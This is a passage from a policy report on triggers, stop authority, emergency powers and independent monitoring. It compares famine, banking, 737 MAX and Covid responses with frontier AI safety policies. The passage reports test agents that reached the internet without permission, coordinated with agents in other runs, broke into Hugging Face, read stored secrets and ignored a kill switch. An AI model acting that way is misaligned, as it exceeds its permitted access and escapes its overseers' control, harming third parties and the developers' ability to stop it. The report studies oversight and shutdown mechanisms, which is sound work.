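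The rush reduced the programme's reach. WFP had planned to pay 55,500 households but paid fewer than half that many. It had time to hire only one mobile-money company, bKash, and had to leave out households on its lists that had no working bKash account.

Pople and colleagues used those households as a comparison group. They surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had left out, all from the same lists. Recipients were 23% more likely to have moved livestock to safety before the peak. Three months later, their children were 5% more likely to have eaten three meals the previous day.

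The effect on hunger during the flood looks much larger. Among households without cash, 29% later recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without eating. Recipients were 62% less likely to say so, which implies a rate of about 11%. The true effect could be smaller, because people were recalling a chaotic month five months afterward. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, put the reduction at 36%.

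The study was not randomised, and recipients had slightly more schooling than non-recipients, although the benefits to welfare looked similar among people with no schooling. More importantly, the study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from being early. Among households paid on 14 July, each extra day between payment and the local peak was associated with slightly better meals for children and higher life satisfaction, but neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The best evidence on timing is indirect. The first survey took place about when conventional aid would have arrived, so the households without cash show what people go through while they wait for it.

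### Famine after eleven months of warnings

In 2011, Somalia had famine warnings but no agreed trigger for acting on them. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) reports that the two main forecasting bodies issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors between August 2010 and July 2011. One of the two, the US-government-funded network FEWS NET, says in *When early warning is not enough* (2012) that these included a specific famine warning in March 2011.

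Funding barely increased until the UN declared famine on 20 July. Donors had given $309 million by that day and $625 million by a month later. The famine killed an estimated 258,000 people, according to a later mortality study cited in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013).

The declaration worked as a kind of trigger, but its threshold was K itself. Officials declare famine when people are already dying in large numbers, so donors who wait for the declaration are too late to prevent the famine. No rule obliges donors to pay after a declaration, either. A policy brief listed on Feinstein International Center's *The Somalia Famine of 2011-2012* finds, with one exception, little evidence that declarations since 2011 have led to a rapid increase in funding.

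Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and forecasting bodies about why they had waited. Donor officials feared that colleagues would trace a wasted grant back to them, but nobody held them responsible in the same way for a late one. Staff at one agency were slow to raise the alarm because they thought an emergency response would break their budget. They didn't know the agency had funding arrangements for this situation. Bailey recommends phased plans that start with measures useful whether or not the crisis comes, and funding tied to triggers that donors agree to in advance.

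A funding trigger would not have been enough in Somalia. Seal and Bailey list five things an agency needs to respond in time: a presence in the area, access to the people at risk, money, operational capacity and legal protection. WFP had withdrawn from the south in January 2010, after attacks on its staff and a report that armed groups were diverting its food. Al Shabaab, the Islamist group that controlled the area, then banned WFP. Other agencies feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law if they worked there. Even if the money had arrived in March, few organisations could have spent it where people were starving.

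The comparison with Bangladesh makes triggers look better than they are. Bangladesh had good river forecasts, a cooperative government and a phone network that could deliver cash. A false alarm would have done little harm, because it would have given poor families two weeks' food money in a year without a severe flood.

### A trigger on the wrong number

US banking law has used triggers since 1991. In the 1980s, regulators had let many insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded with *prompt corrective action*, which ties compulsory measures to a bank's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. A bank that falls below certain capital ratios must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or take it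 over.

This trigger is legally binding and leaves regulators little room to wait and hope that a bank recovers, so it fixes the weakness that worried Congress. But the indicator it relies on, capital, often falls late, because a bank's accounts may not show a loss until the bank sells an asset or admits that a loan has gone bad.

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds it intended to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a loss nearly as large as its equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules allowed the bank to leave this loss out of its capital, so it still counted as "well capitalized", the best category, and prompt corrective action required nothing of it. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed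 the bank the next day.

Federal Reserve examiners had found weaknesses at the bank, but their findings triggered no compulsory measures because those depended on capital. A threshold based on the market value of the bonds would have been crossed months earlier. Even then, a 90-day deadline, which suits a bank that is slowly running out of capital, is far too long for one whose customers can leave in two days.

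### If-then commitments in AI

Frontier developers call their triggers *if-then commitments*. A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic published the first framework of these commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by mid-2024.

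All three companies described their frameworks as early attempts. Karnofsky (2024) points out in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and DeepMind said it expected its framework to change a lot. He argues that this is a strength, because rigorous risk management like that used in nuclear power could take decades to develop for AI. He thinks companies should adopt rough commitments now and keep improving them, as they do with products, and that critics should complain less about vagueness and more about slow revision. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

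His argument works well for thresholds, which a company should move when it learns they are in the wrong place, but less well for the action that crossing a threshold triggers. A trigger is useful because people keep to it even when they would rather not, and a company that expects to rewrite its policy often can easily do so when it doesn't want to act.

The format has since spread into law and official guidance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) identifies it in the EU's code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU code asks developers to define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models will reach it. This provides most of the inputs for the placement formula. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company Concordia AI published a voluntary framework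 in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make such policies compulsory.

### Triggers that led to action

Anthropic's policy first produced a visible result in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under "ASL-3", the third of its AI Safety Levels. Tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic added filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, though it had not established that it had.

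OpenAI's framework has two main levels. "High" requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" requires them during development as well. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risks. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, according to the model's system card. OpenAI took both precautions without firm proof of danger. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later and restricted the full hacking abilities to a small group.

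OpenAI thus had about seven months between its first High designation in cybersecurity and its first Critical one. If the High level is supposed to give engineers time to build the safeguards that Critical requires, work on any safeguard that takes more than seven months had to start before the High designation.

These triggers changed what the companies did, and faster than any legislature could have. But the companies gave up fairly little, since each model still went on sale. OpenAI gave up more when it paused in August, but both the Critical threshold and the Hugging Face breach were reasons for that pause. In every case the company itself declared that its threshold had been crossed, and outsiders might not know if a company chose not to declare it.

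Capability thresholds also miss some hazards. They mostly concern what a model could help someone do, and companies have usually applied them around the time of release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and the early warnings were about their conduct. A simple trigger for that hazard could be to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet when it should have no access. Applying this rule requires no estimate of K or confidence interval. It would have taken effect in late May, about 46 days before the breach, if the team that saw the access had known the rule and been able to apply it.

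### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The first version of Anthropic's policy made the much more demanding promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's safety procedures.

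Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026 when it released version 3.0, which it described as an update based on more than two years' experience (Anthropic, 2026). The new text says the change was "driven by a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on what every developer does. In GovAI's summary of the reasoning, a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Issuepedia's record of the interview, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

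Version 3.0 still has a table of capability thresholds and the safeguards that each calls for, but as a recommendation to the whole industry, separate from Anthropic's own plans. Anthropic now promises to delay development, the most expensive action, only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. It will also publish risk reports every three to six months, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which cites *TIME*.

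Anthropic is right that the public gains little from one company's pause if a rival releases an equally dangerous model anyway. But Anthropic's leaders knew about competition when they made the promise in 2023, and other people relied on it. A pause pledge is supposed to take effect when safeguards fall behind. Chris Painter of METR, who read an early draft, told *TIME* that the change showed a company moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

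*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise its policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. In a discussion of the post, one commenter quotes a passage from an earlier article about if-then commitments in general. The passage promises delay if needed and mentions no exception for rivals that press ahead. Both readings have some support. This ambiguity was part of the problem, because the exception was the policy's most important term and even people who followed the policy closely disagreed about whether it was there.

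In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that Anthropic has replaced hard limits with its own judgement of whether a release's benefits exceed its risks. He says many outsiders think the company broke its word, and that some no longer trust any developer's safety commitments. In an assurance game, where each company will pause only if it expects the others to, that loss of trust makes every company less likely to pause. Zvi also gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change, which he considers far better than quietly altering the policy just before a release.

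### Exchanging plans beforehand

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes that institutions share their if-then plans with one another before a crisis. A public authority would keep a list of scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. For each scenario, developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a standard form stating what condition would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and incompatibilities, and exercises would test the plans.

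After Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI took four more days to work out that the attacking agents were its own. If every developer had filed a plan to check its running tests within 24 hours of any public report of an attack by agents, OpenAI might have found the connection within a day.

Exchanging plans could also revive something like the pledge that Anthropic gave up. A developer could promise to pause at a given threshold if named rivals had filed the same promise, which might be enough in an assurance game. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay. That is a reason to agree on a specific threshold even if nobody is sure it is the right one.

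In a prisoner's dilemma, companies would file generous plans and break them. Mengesha suggests making each company post a bond that it loses if it fails to act. In the earlier example with one failed safety test, a company gains $90 million by releasing its model while its rival waits, and saves $150 million by releasing when its rival does. A bond of more than $90 million would make waiting the better choice for a company that expects its rival to wait, and a bond of more than $150 million would do so whatever the rival does.

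The proposal has other weaknesses, several of which Mengesha acknowledges. Companies may file plans that they can't carry out, and officials may see a full registry and wrongly conclude that they are prepared. Whoever chooses the scenarios can leave out the awkward ones. Rivals, especially in different countries, will not want to reveal their vulnerabilities. Mengesha would therefore restrict access to the detailed plans and start with a few willing organisations and regular exercises. That seems right, because even two companies that swap plans and phone numbers would respond faster than OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

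### Which designs survive pressure

A trigger is harder to stick to when the action costs more than the people responsible want to spend. The Bangladesh design has lasted because its funders set the money aside beforehand and a false alarm does little harm. WFP used it again in July 2024, four days before a flood (ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory Action Activation Bangladesh, July 2024*). ReliefWeb reports that a few months later the same UN fund released $3.4 million for floods in Nepal within six minutes of the trigger.

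The AI triggers that have led to action also called for manageable measures, and they took effect when a company could not rule out danger. Both features are worth copying. Having to prove safety gives a company a reason to finish testing quickly, whereas a company that must prove danger before it acts can always ask for another test, as the wide interval for Mythos suggests.

Triggers that are expensive to act on need more support. Anthropic alone would have borne the cost of its pledge, and it kept the right to change the rule. It dropped the pledge without reporting that it had ever paused under it. Making such a promise conditional on rivals doing the same would reduce the cost of keeping it, and requiring notice of changes would make it harder to escape. If a developer had to give six months' notice before weakening a threshold, it could not rewrite the rule to suit a model that was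 ready for release, though it could still correct a threshold that was plainly wrong.

Prompt corrective action has lasted more than three decades because Congress put it into law and banks cannot opt out. It also shows that a trigger can be almost impossible to evade and still fail if it depends on a number that changes too late. This is a reason to use several indicators for AI, each with its own threshold, and to cover conduct as well as capability. A hazard that does not show up in one indicator may still trigger another.

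## Authority to stop work and emergency powers

No company can write a trigger for every hazard. When a warning matches none of the agreed triggers, someone has to decide whether to halt the work, and it helps if everyone already knows who that is. *Stop authority* is the recognised right of a named person or body to halt work without further approval. Governments have *emergency powers*, which let them act faster or go further than ordinary procedure allows.

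### Stopping work inside a company

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops if they can't fix the fault before the car leaves the workstation. Most stops are short, so pulling the cord doesn't take much courage.

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig also had the authority to stop work. On 20 April 2010 a pressure test on the well gave abnormal readings. The crew accepted an explanation that investigators later rejected, and carried on. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people. The rig cost BP about $1 million a day and was weeks behind schedule, so stopping would have added an obvious and immediate expense, and nobody could have been sure afterwards that it had prevented a blowout.

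OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar choice in June 2026 and let the hacking test continue. If work has to stop until someone clears it, people who want to continue have to show that it is safe, and people who want to stop no longer have to show that it is dangerous.

The default matters only when the evidence is unclear, as early evidence often is. Suppose responders receive 100 alerts, 15 of them real, and have half an hour to investigate each.

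| What responders establish in 30 minutes | Real alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | 5 | 0 |
| The alarm is false | 0 | 70 |
| Neither | 10 | 15 |

If the default is to continue, five activities are stopped and ten real hazards continue. If the default is to stop, all 15 hazards are caught, but there are also 15 unnecessary stops. Stopping by default is better as long as leaving one real hazard running does more harm than one and a half unnecessary stops. That condition is easy to meet when the activity is a test that engineers can restart the next morning.

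Stopping by default also puts the burden of proof on the people with the most information. The team running a test knows what its agents are supposed to do and can explain an odd log entry faster than the security staff can. But the team also wants to resume the test, and may settle for a reassuring explanation, as the rig's crew did, so someone outside the team should judge whether the explanation is good enough.

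### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI adopted a version of this default after the Hugging Face breach, with its 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts. According to its technical report, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a problem, and it pages them at any hour if the alert is severe. A pause should therefore follow within about an hour. The company is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

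On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. Agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43, nearly three hours before responders began stopping the tests. A pause within an hour of the alert would have come by 13:03, at least 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets. This assumes staff would have classed the alert as severe, which isn't certain, because it concerned unusual activity by internal accounts and staff connected it to the hacking test only later.

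The effectiveness of the 30-minute rule therefore depends on how well alerts are classified. OpenAI is drawing up severity levels for behaviour such as trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with agents in other runs without permission, or bypassing another company's security. The first two of these had already happened by late May.

OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Approving a restart deserves as much care as pausing work. On 7 July the company restarted its tests before the leaders of its incident response understood how the agents had been cooperating. A restart rule could require a written account of what had happened and approval from someone outside the research team.

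Under the plan, responders "have the option" to end an experiment, but OpenAI has not said whether a research director could overrule them. Responders also need a shutdown mechanism that works. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that ignored a "kill switch" and got past several other safeguards before staff stopped it by hand. After the July alert, OpenAI took until the next day to block every new run of the hacking test. It is now building tools to halt all tests of a given type at once.

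### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft type without court approval. They had that power throughout the Boeing 737 MAX crisis but took more than four months to use it.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Investigators soon had evidence that a faulty sensor had led the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the US regulator, the FAA, ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the problem. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing changed the software.

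The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change. The FAA's analysis assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the fault correctly. It also spread the predicted crashes over decades, so one in the next few months looked unlikely. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

| Regulator | Date of grounding | Days after the second crash | Days after the first crash |
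|---|---|---|---|
| China, Indonesia | 11 March 2019 | 1 | 133 |
| Australia, Singapore, UK, EU | 12 March | 2 | 134 |
| Canada, United States | 13 March | 3 | 135 |

China's regulator acted because the crashes looked alike. Both aircraft were nearly new and had crashed soon after take-off. The FAA knew this too, but on 12 March it said its review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It reversed its decision a day later, when satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes. In effect, China wanted evidence that the aircraft was safe before it flew again, while the FAA waited for evidence of danger. National interest may have played a part, since Boeing is American, although Chinese airlines flew about a quarter of the fleet and bore much of the cost.

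The United States grounded the 737 MAX two days after China, and none crashed in those two days, though critics at the time complained that it was among the last to act. Every regulator in the table had let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, and that decision led to the deaths in the second. Most of them relied on the FAA to judge an American aircraft, and the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes did not become public until December 2019.

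Regulators also had a reason to hesitate before grounding the aircraft, because they would then need proof that it was safe before letting it fly again. The FAA took 20 months to lift its order, and the grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. A frontier model suspended for 20 months would be obsolete.

### An emergency declaration without power

In the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) acted earlier but had almost no power to make anyone else act. On 30 January 2020, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China, it declared a public health emergency of international concern, then its highest level of alert. The declaration let WHO issue recommendations, which governments were free to ignore. WHO advised against travel restrictions, but the United States announced some the next day.

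Most governments did little to prepare in February, which an independent panel later called a lost month. Britain's first lockdown began 53 days after the declaration. Governments have since added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but WHO still can't compel them to act. An international body that could only declare an AI emergency would have the same weakness. It could help governments understand a warning, but each would still decide how to respond.

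### Powers that governments already have

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission can also require safety measures if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A company that refuses can be fined. Before ordering any of these steps, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any promises the company offers binding, which may get a result sooner than an order the company contests.

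This is the clearest power of its kind in a major market, but the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model that did the most to break into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Commission would have had trouble stopping OpenAI's test even if it had known about it.

The United States has no such law, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department extended an older export-control law to cover two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later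 Commerce let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)).

This measure took effect faster than any other government measure in this history, but its legal basis was weak. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Commerce relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence when the risk of a product reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable. Commerce used these powers to cover every foreign person.

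It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Other statutes are no better suited to halting a test. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) mentions the arms export rules and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That Act requires a threat that comes largely from outside the United States, which would be hard to show if agents escaped from an American company's test. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, but that is very different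 from halting a test.

China already treats AI as a possible source of national emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In the response phase, authorities can suspend business activities that might worsen the harm. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and guidelines issued that September sort AI incidents into four levels of severity.

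These rules cover harmful content and ordinary security failures in much more detail than catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues propose adding if-then commitments, based on capability thresholds, to the first two phases. A developer would publish its commitments during prevention and test its models against them at fixed intervals during monitoring. This would warn officials earlier, but the proposal is mainly about preventing emergencies and would still need a rule for who halts a model when a developer crosses a threshold without the promised safeguards.

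### Proposals for a power to halt models

American lawmakers have made several proposals to give the government explicit power to stop dangerous AI models. The House's FRONTIER Act would let the government halt their deployment, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International). The Senate negotiators' draft would let it block the release of models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Nobody had published the Senate text by mid-September, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

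Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, to halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The threat would also have to be "foreseeable and imminent", according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, and no other federal agency could halt a model.

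| Power | Who orders the halt | Main condition | When a court is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Afterwards, if the company appeals |
| US export controls, as used in June | Commerce Department | A threat to national security | Afterwards, if someone sues |
| Senate draft | US government | It judges the model unsafe | Afterwards, if the company appeals |
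| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Before the halt |

Even if officials must go to a judge first, a federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours in urgent cases, sometimes without hearing the other side. Such an order usually lasts up to 14 days. Gathering enough evidence to persuade the judge could take much longer. That delay may not matter for a release planned weeks ahead, but the agents inside Hugging Face went from running code to controlling groups of servers in under 13 hours. A government that has to build a court case first would probably be too late in a case like that. A sensible law could let officials order a very short stop themselves and require a judge's approval to extend it.

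Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own draft, which would apparently have prevented Commerce from acting alone to order the June shutdown. Still, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

### The threshold applied to the Hugging Face breach

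Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But the draft's threshold covers imminent harm, so a breach that ended up doing limited damage could still have met the threshold while it was under way.

Suppose the Commerce Department had learned about the agents on Sunday 12 July, while they were inside Hugging Face's systems, and had gone to a judge that day. It could easily have shown that the danger came from a cyberattack and from models outside their developer's control, but the rest of its case would have been harder to prove.

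- *Damage above $1 billion.* The agents stole credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Those losses were probably nowhere near $1 billion, so Commerce would have had to rely on what the agents could do next. Other organisations download models and datasets from Hugging Face. Commerce would have needed evidence that the agents could alter those files, and an estimate of the damage if they spread malicious code to thousands of users.
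- *Imminence.* The agents were looking for answers to a test, and a judge could reasonably doubt that they were about to sabotage anything. Commerce could reply that nobody had expected them to break into Hugging Face for the answers either.
- *A use that the bill covers.* The agents were in an internal test. Published summaries of the draft refer to a model's "release or use" or its "release or deployment", and it isn't clear that either phrase includes testing.

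On this evidence, the application would probably have failed, although stopping the test was clearly worthwhile. Suppose a week's pause would have cost OpenAI $5 million and prevented 80% of a possible $1 billion loss. Pausing would then be worthwhile if the chance of the loss exceeded 5 / (0.8 × 1,000), or about 0.6%. A 2% chance would have been ample reason to stop, but few judges would call a loss that unlikely imminent.

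The draft has one threshold for every kind of halt. More than $1 billion in damage is a reasonable condition for withdrawing a widely used model from customers for months, but it is far too high for pausing one internal test over a weekend. A bill could set a lower threshold for short and narrow stops, just as the simple rule does when the cost of acting (C) is low.

The draft's reporting deadline would not have helped either, because outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk and the breach lasted less than 60 hours.

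### Whether stronger powers save lives

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, compared natural disasters across countries and found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power. Writing for Verfassungsblog (2020), a website about constitutional law, they reported that declared states of emergency were also associated with more deaths, after allowing for the size of the disaster.

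These are correlations, and countries with strong emergency powers differ from others in ways that also affect deaths. In separate work on why countries adopt such powers, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that disaster-prone countries tend to have weaker emergency powers. Those countries also get more practice at handling disasters, so they may lose fewer people in each one for reasons unrelated to their constitutions.

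To see how this could mislead, suppose that emergency powers have no effect on deaths. An earthquake kills 100 people in a country that is used to earthquakes and 200 in one that isn't, and half of the countries are used to them. If 80% of those countries have weak powers and 80% of the others have strong powers, the average is 120 deaths under weak powers and 180 under strong powers, so strong powers would seem to raise deaths by half.

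Other differences between countries could bias the result in either direction. Countries with a recent history of coups have stronger emergency powers, and may also have worse hospitals and roads. But richer countries also have stronger emergency powers, and they usually lose fewer people in disasters. The finding about declarations may also reflect severity, since governments are more likely to declare an emergency when a disaster is worse than the statistics capture. Declarations could then be associated with more deaths without causing them, just as patients who call an ambulance die more often than patients who don't.

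The research still gives good reason to doubt that more power automatically leads to a better response, but it is less relevant to halting an AI model. After an earthquake, a government has to deliver food, shelter and medical care to many places, and extra legal authority may not help with any of this work. Stopping a test at one company depends much more on having the authority to order it.

### Abuse and its remedies

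Governments also misuse emergency powers. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali's *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, roughly one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely to break their own constitutions, and political turmoil led to unlawful declarations more often than natural disasters did.

In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely in countries with a better rule of law. Perhaps governments used to legal limits have more rules to break when they act quickly.

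The American order of June 2026 raised some of the same worries as a state of emergency, though it was not one. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government had acted on a report from Amazon about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that an official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

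Commerce did not publish the letter, so outsiders can't judge who was right or whether the danger, even if unlikely, justified an 18-day suspension. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that a series of such private decisions can become a rule that nobody debated. The administration had also barred Anthropic from Pentagon work in February. Nothing published shows that the June order was retaliation, but retaliation is easy to suspect and hard to disprove when the government can act on vague grounds and keep its reasons secret.

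One remedy is to narrow the grounds for declaring an emergency. Bjørnskov and colleagues found more unlawful emergencies in countries whose constitutions allow emergencies for a longer list of reasons. Bjørnskov and Voigt had earlier found that basic rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to declare. But grounds can also be too narrow, as the Hugging Face example suggests. A law could limit the kinds of hazard that justify a halt without requiring a billion-dollar loss in every case.

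A court hearing within a few days of any halt would protect a company more than a win a year later. The June export controls ended after 18 days, when Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Few lawsuits finish that quickly. Anthropic is also fighting a separate government decision to label it a supply chain risk, and in October its supporters were still asking an appeals court to rehear that case (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

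An expiry date on an order to halt work means the government has to justify the halt again, rather than the company having to challenge it. This works only if renewal takes effort. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, but presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. An order to halt an AI model could expire after 14 days unless officials published their evidence, with secret details removed, and persuaded a judge to extend it. A short first order would also make officials less afraid of acting on an uncertain warning, since a mistake would delay the company by two weeks at most.

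### Rehearsing a crisis

Officials will use a power faster if they have practised using it. Governments usually prepare by ranking risks by likelihood and impact, then planning for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach doesn't suit AI because nobody can estimate the likelihoods. Ranking risks can also fail for familiar hazards. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a virus that spread through people without symptoms.

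Their method starts from what a government would need to be able to do. It covers four kinds of crisis: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and a dangerous concentration of power. For each kind, planners choose eight scenarios that differ as much as possible on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then take a list of capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, and ask three things about each one in each scenario:

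- Would it apply?
- Could the government use it in time without special preparation?
- Is it necessary, or could something else replace it?

Capabilities that pass are also scored for effectiveness and side effects. A government can then choose the ones that help in most scenarios, or the ones that are essential in the worst ones.

In the pilot, the researchers themselves rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, and none more than twice. In most cases they judged that a government could not use a capability in time unless it had prepared. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most priorities. But when the researchers counted only measures that would decisively end a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. These numbers may change with more raters, but they suggest a real risk that a government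 could set up committees and still be unable to stop a crisis.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each worked 90% of the time and failures were independent, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time, so a government can look well prepared on each capability and still be likely to fail. If each worked 98% of the time, all 12 would work together 78% of the time.

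Exercises help to find weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues suggest one in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Participants would have to say who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order the cloud company to shut the machines down. In 2026, American officials would have struggled to name such a law. Tom's Hardware reports that leading developers are also running scenarios about runaway AI.

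Exercises are useful only if someone fixes the problems they reveal. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016, but had not carried out many of the recommendations when Covid-19 arrived. Developers can make their drills harder to ignore by stopping real work. A company could send an unannounced alert on a Saturday night, let the on-call engineer halt a live test, and measure the time until the last machine stops.

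## Independent monitors

When a developer runs its own drill, outsiders must rely on its account of how quickly the machines stopped. An *independent monitor* is a body outside the developer that examines its systems or conduct and can report what it finds. It may notice a hazard that the developer's staff have missed or explained away, and a developer that expects a check may be more careful. Both benefits depend on the monitor being willing to report bad news.

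Four questions help to show how free it is to do so:

- Who pays the monitor?
- Who decides what it examines?
- Who grants it access?
- Who controls what it publishes?

If the answer to all four questions is "the developer", the monitor is in effect a consultant. It also matters whether anyone has to act on the findings, because even a completely independent report can go unread.

### A trial with polluting factories

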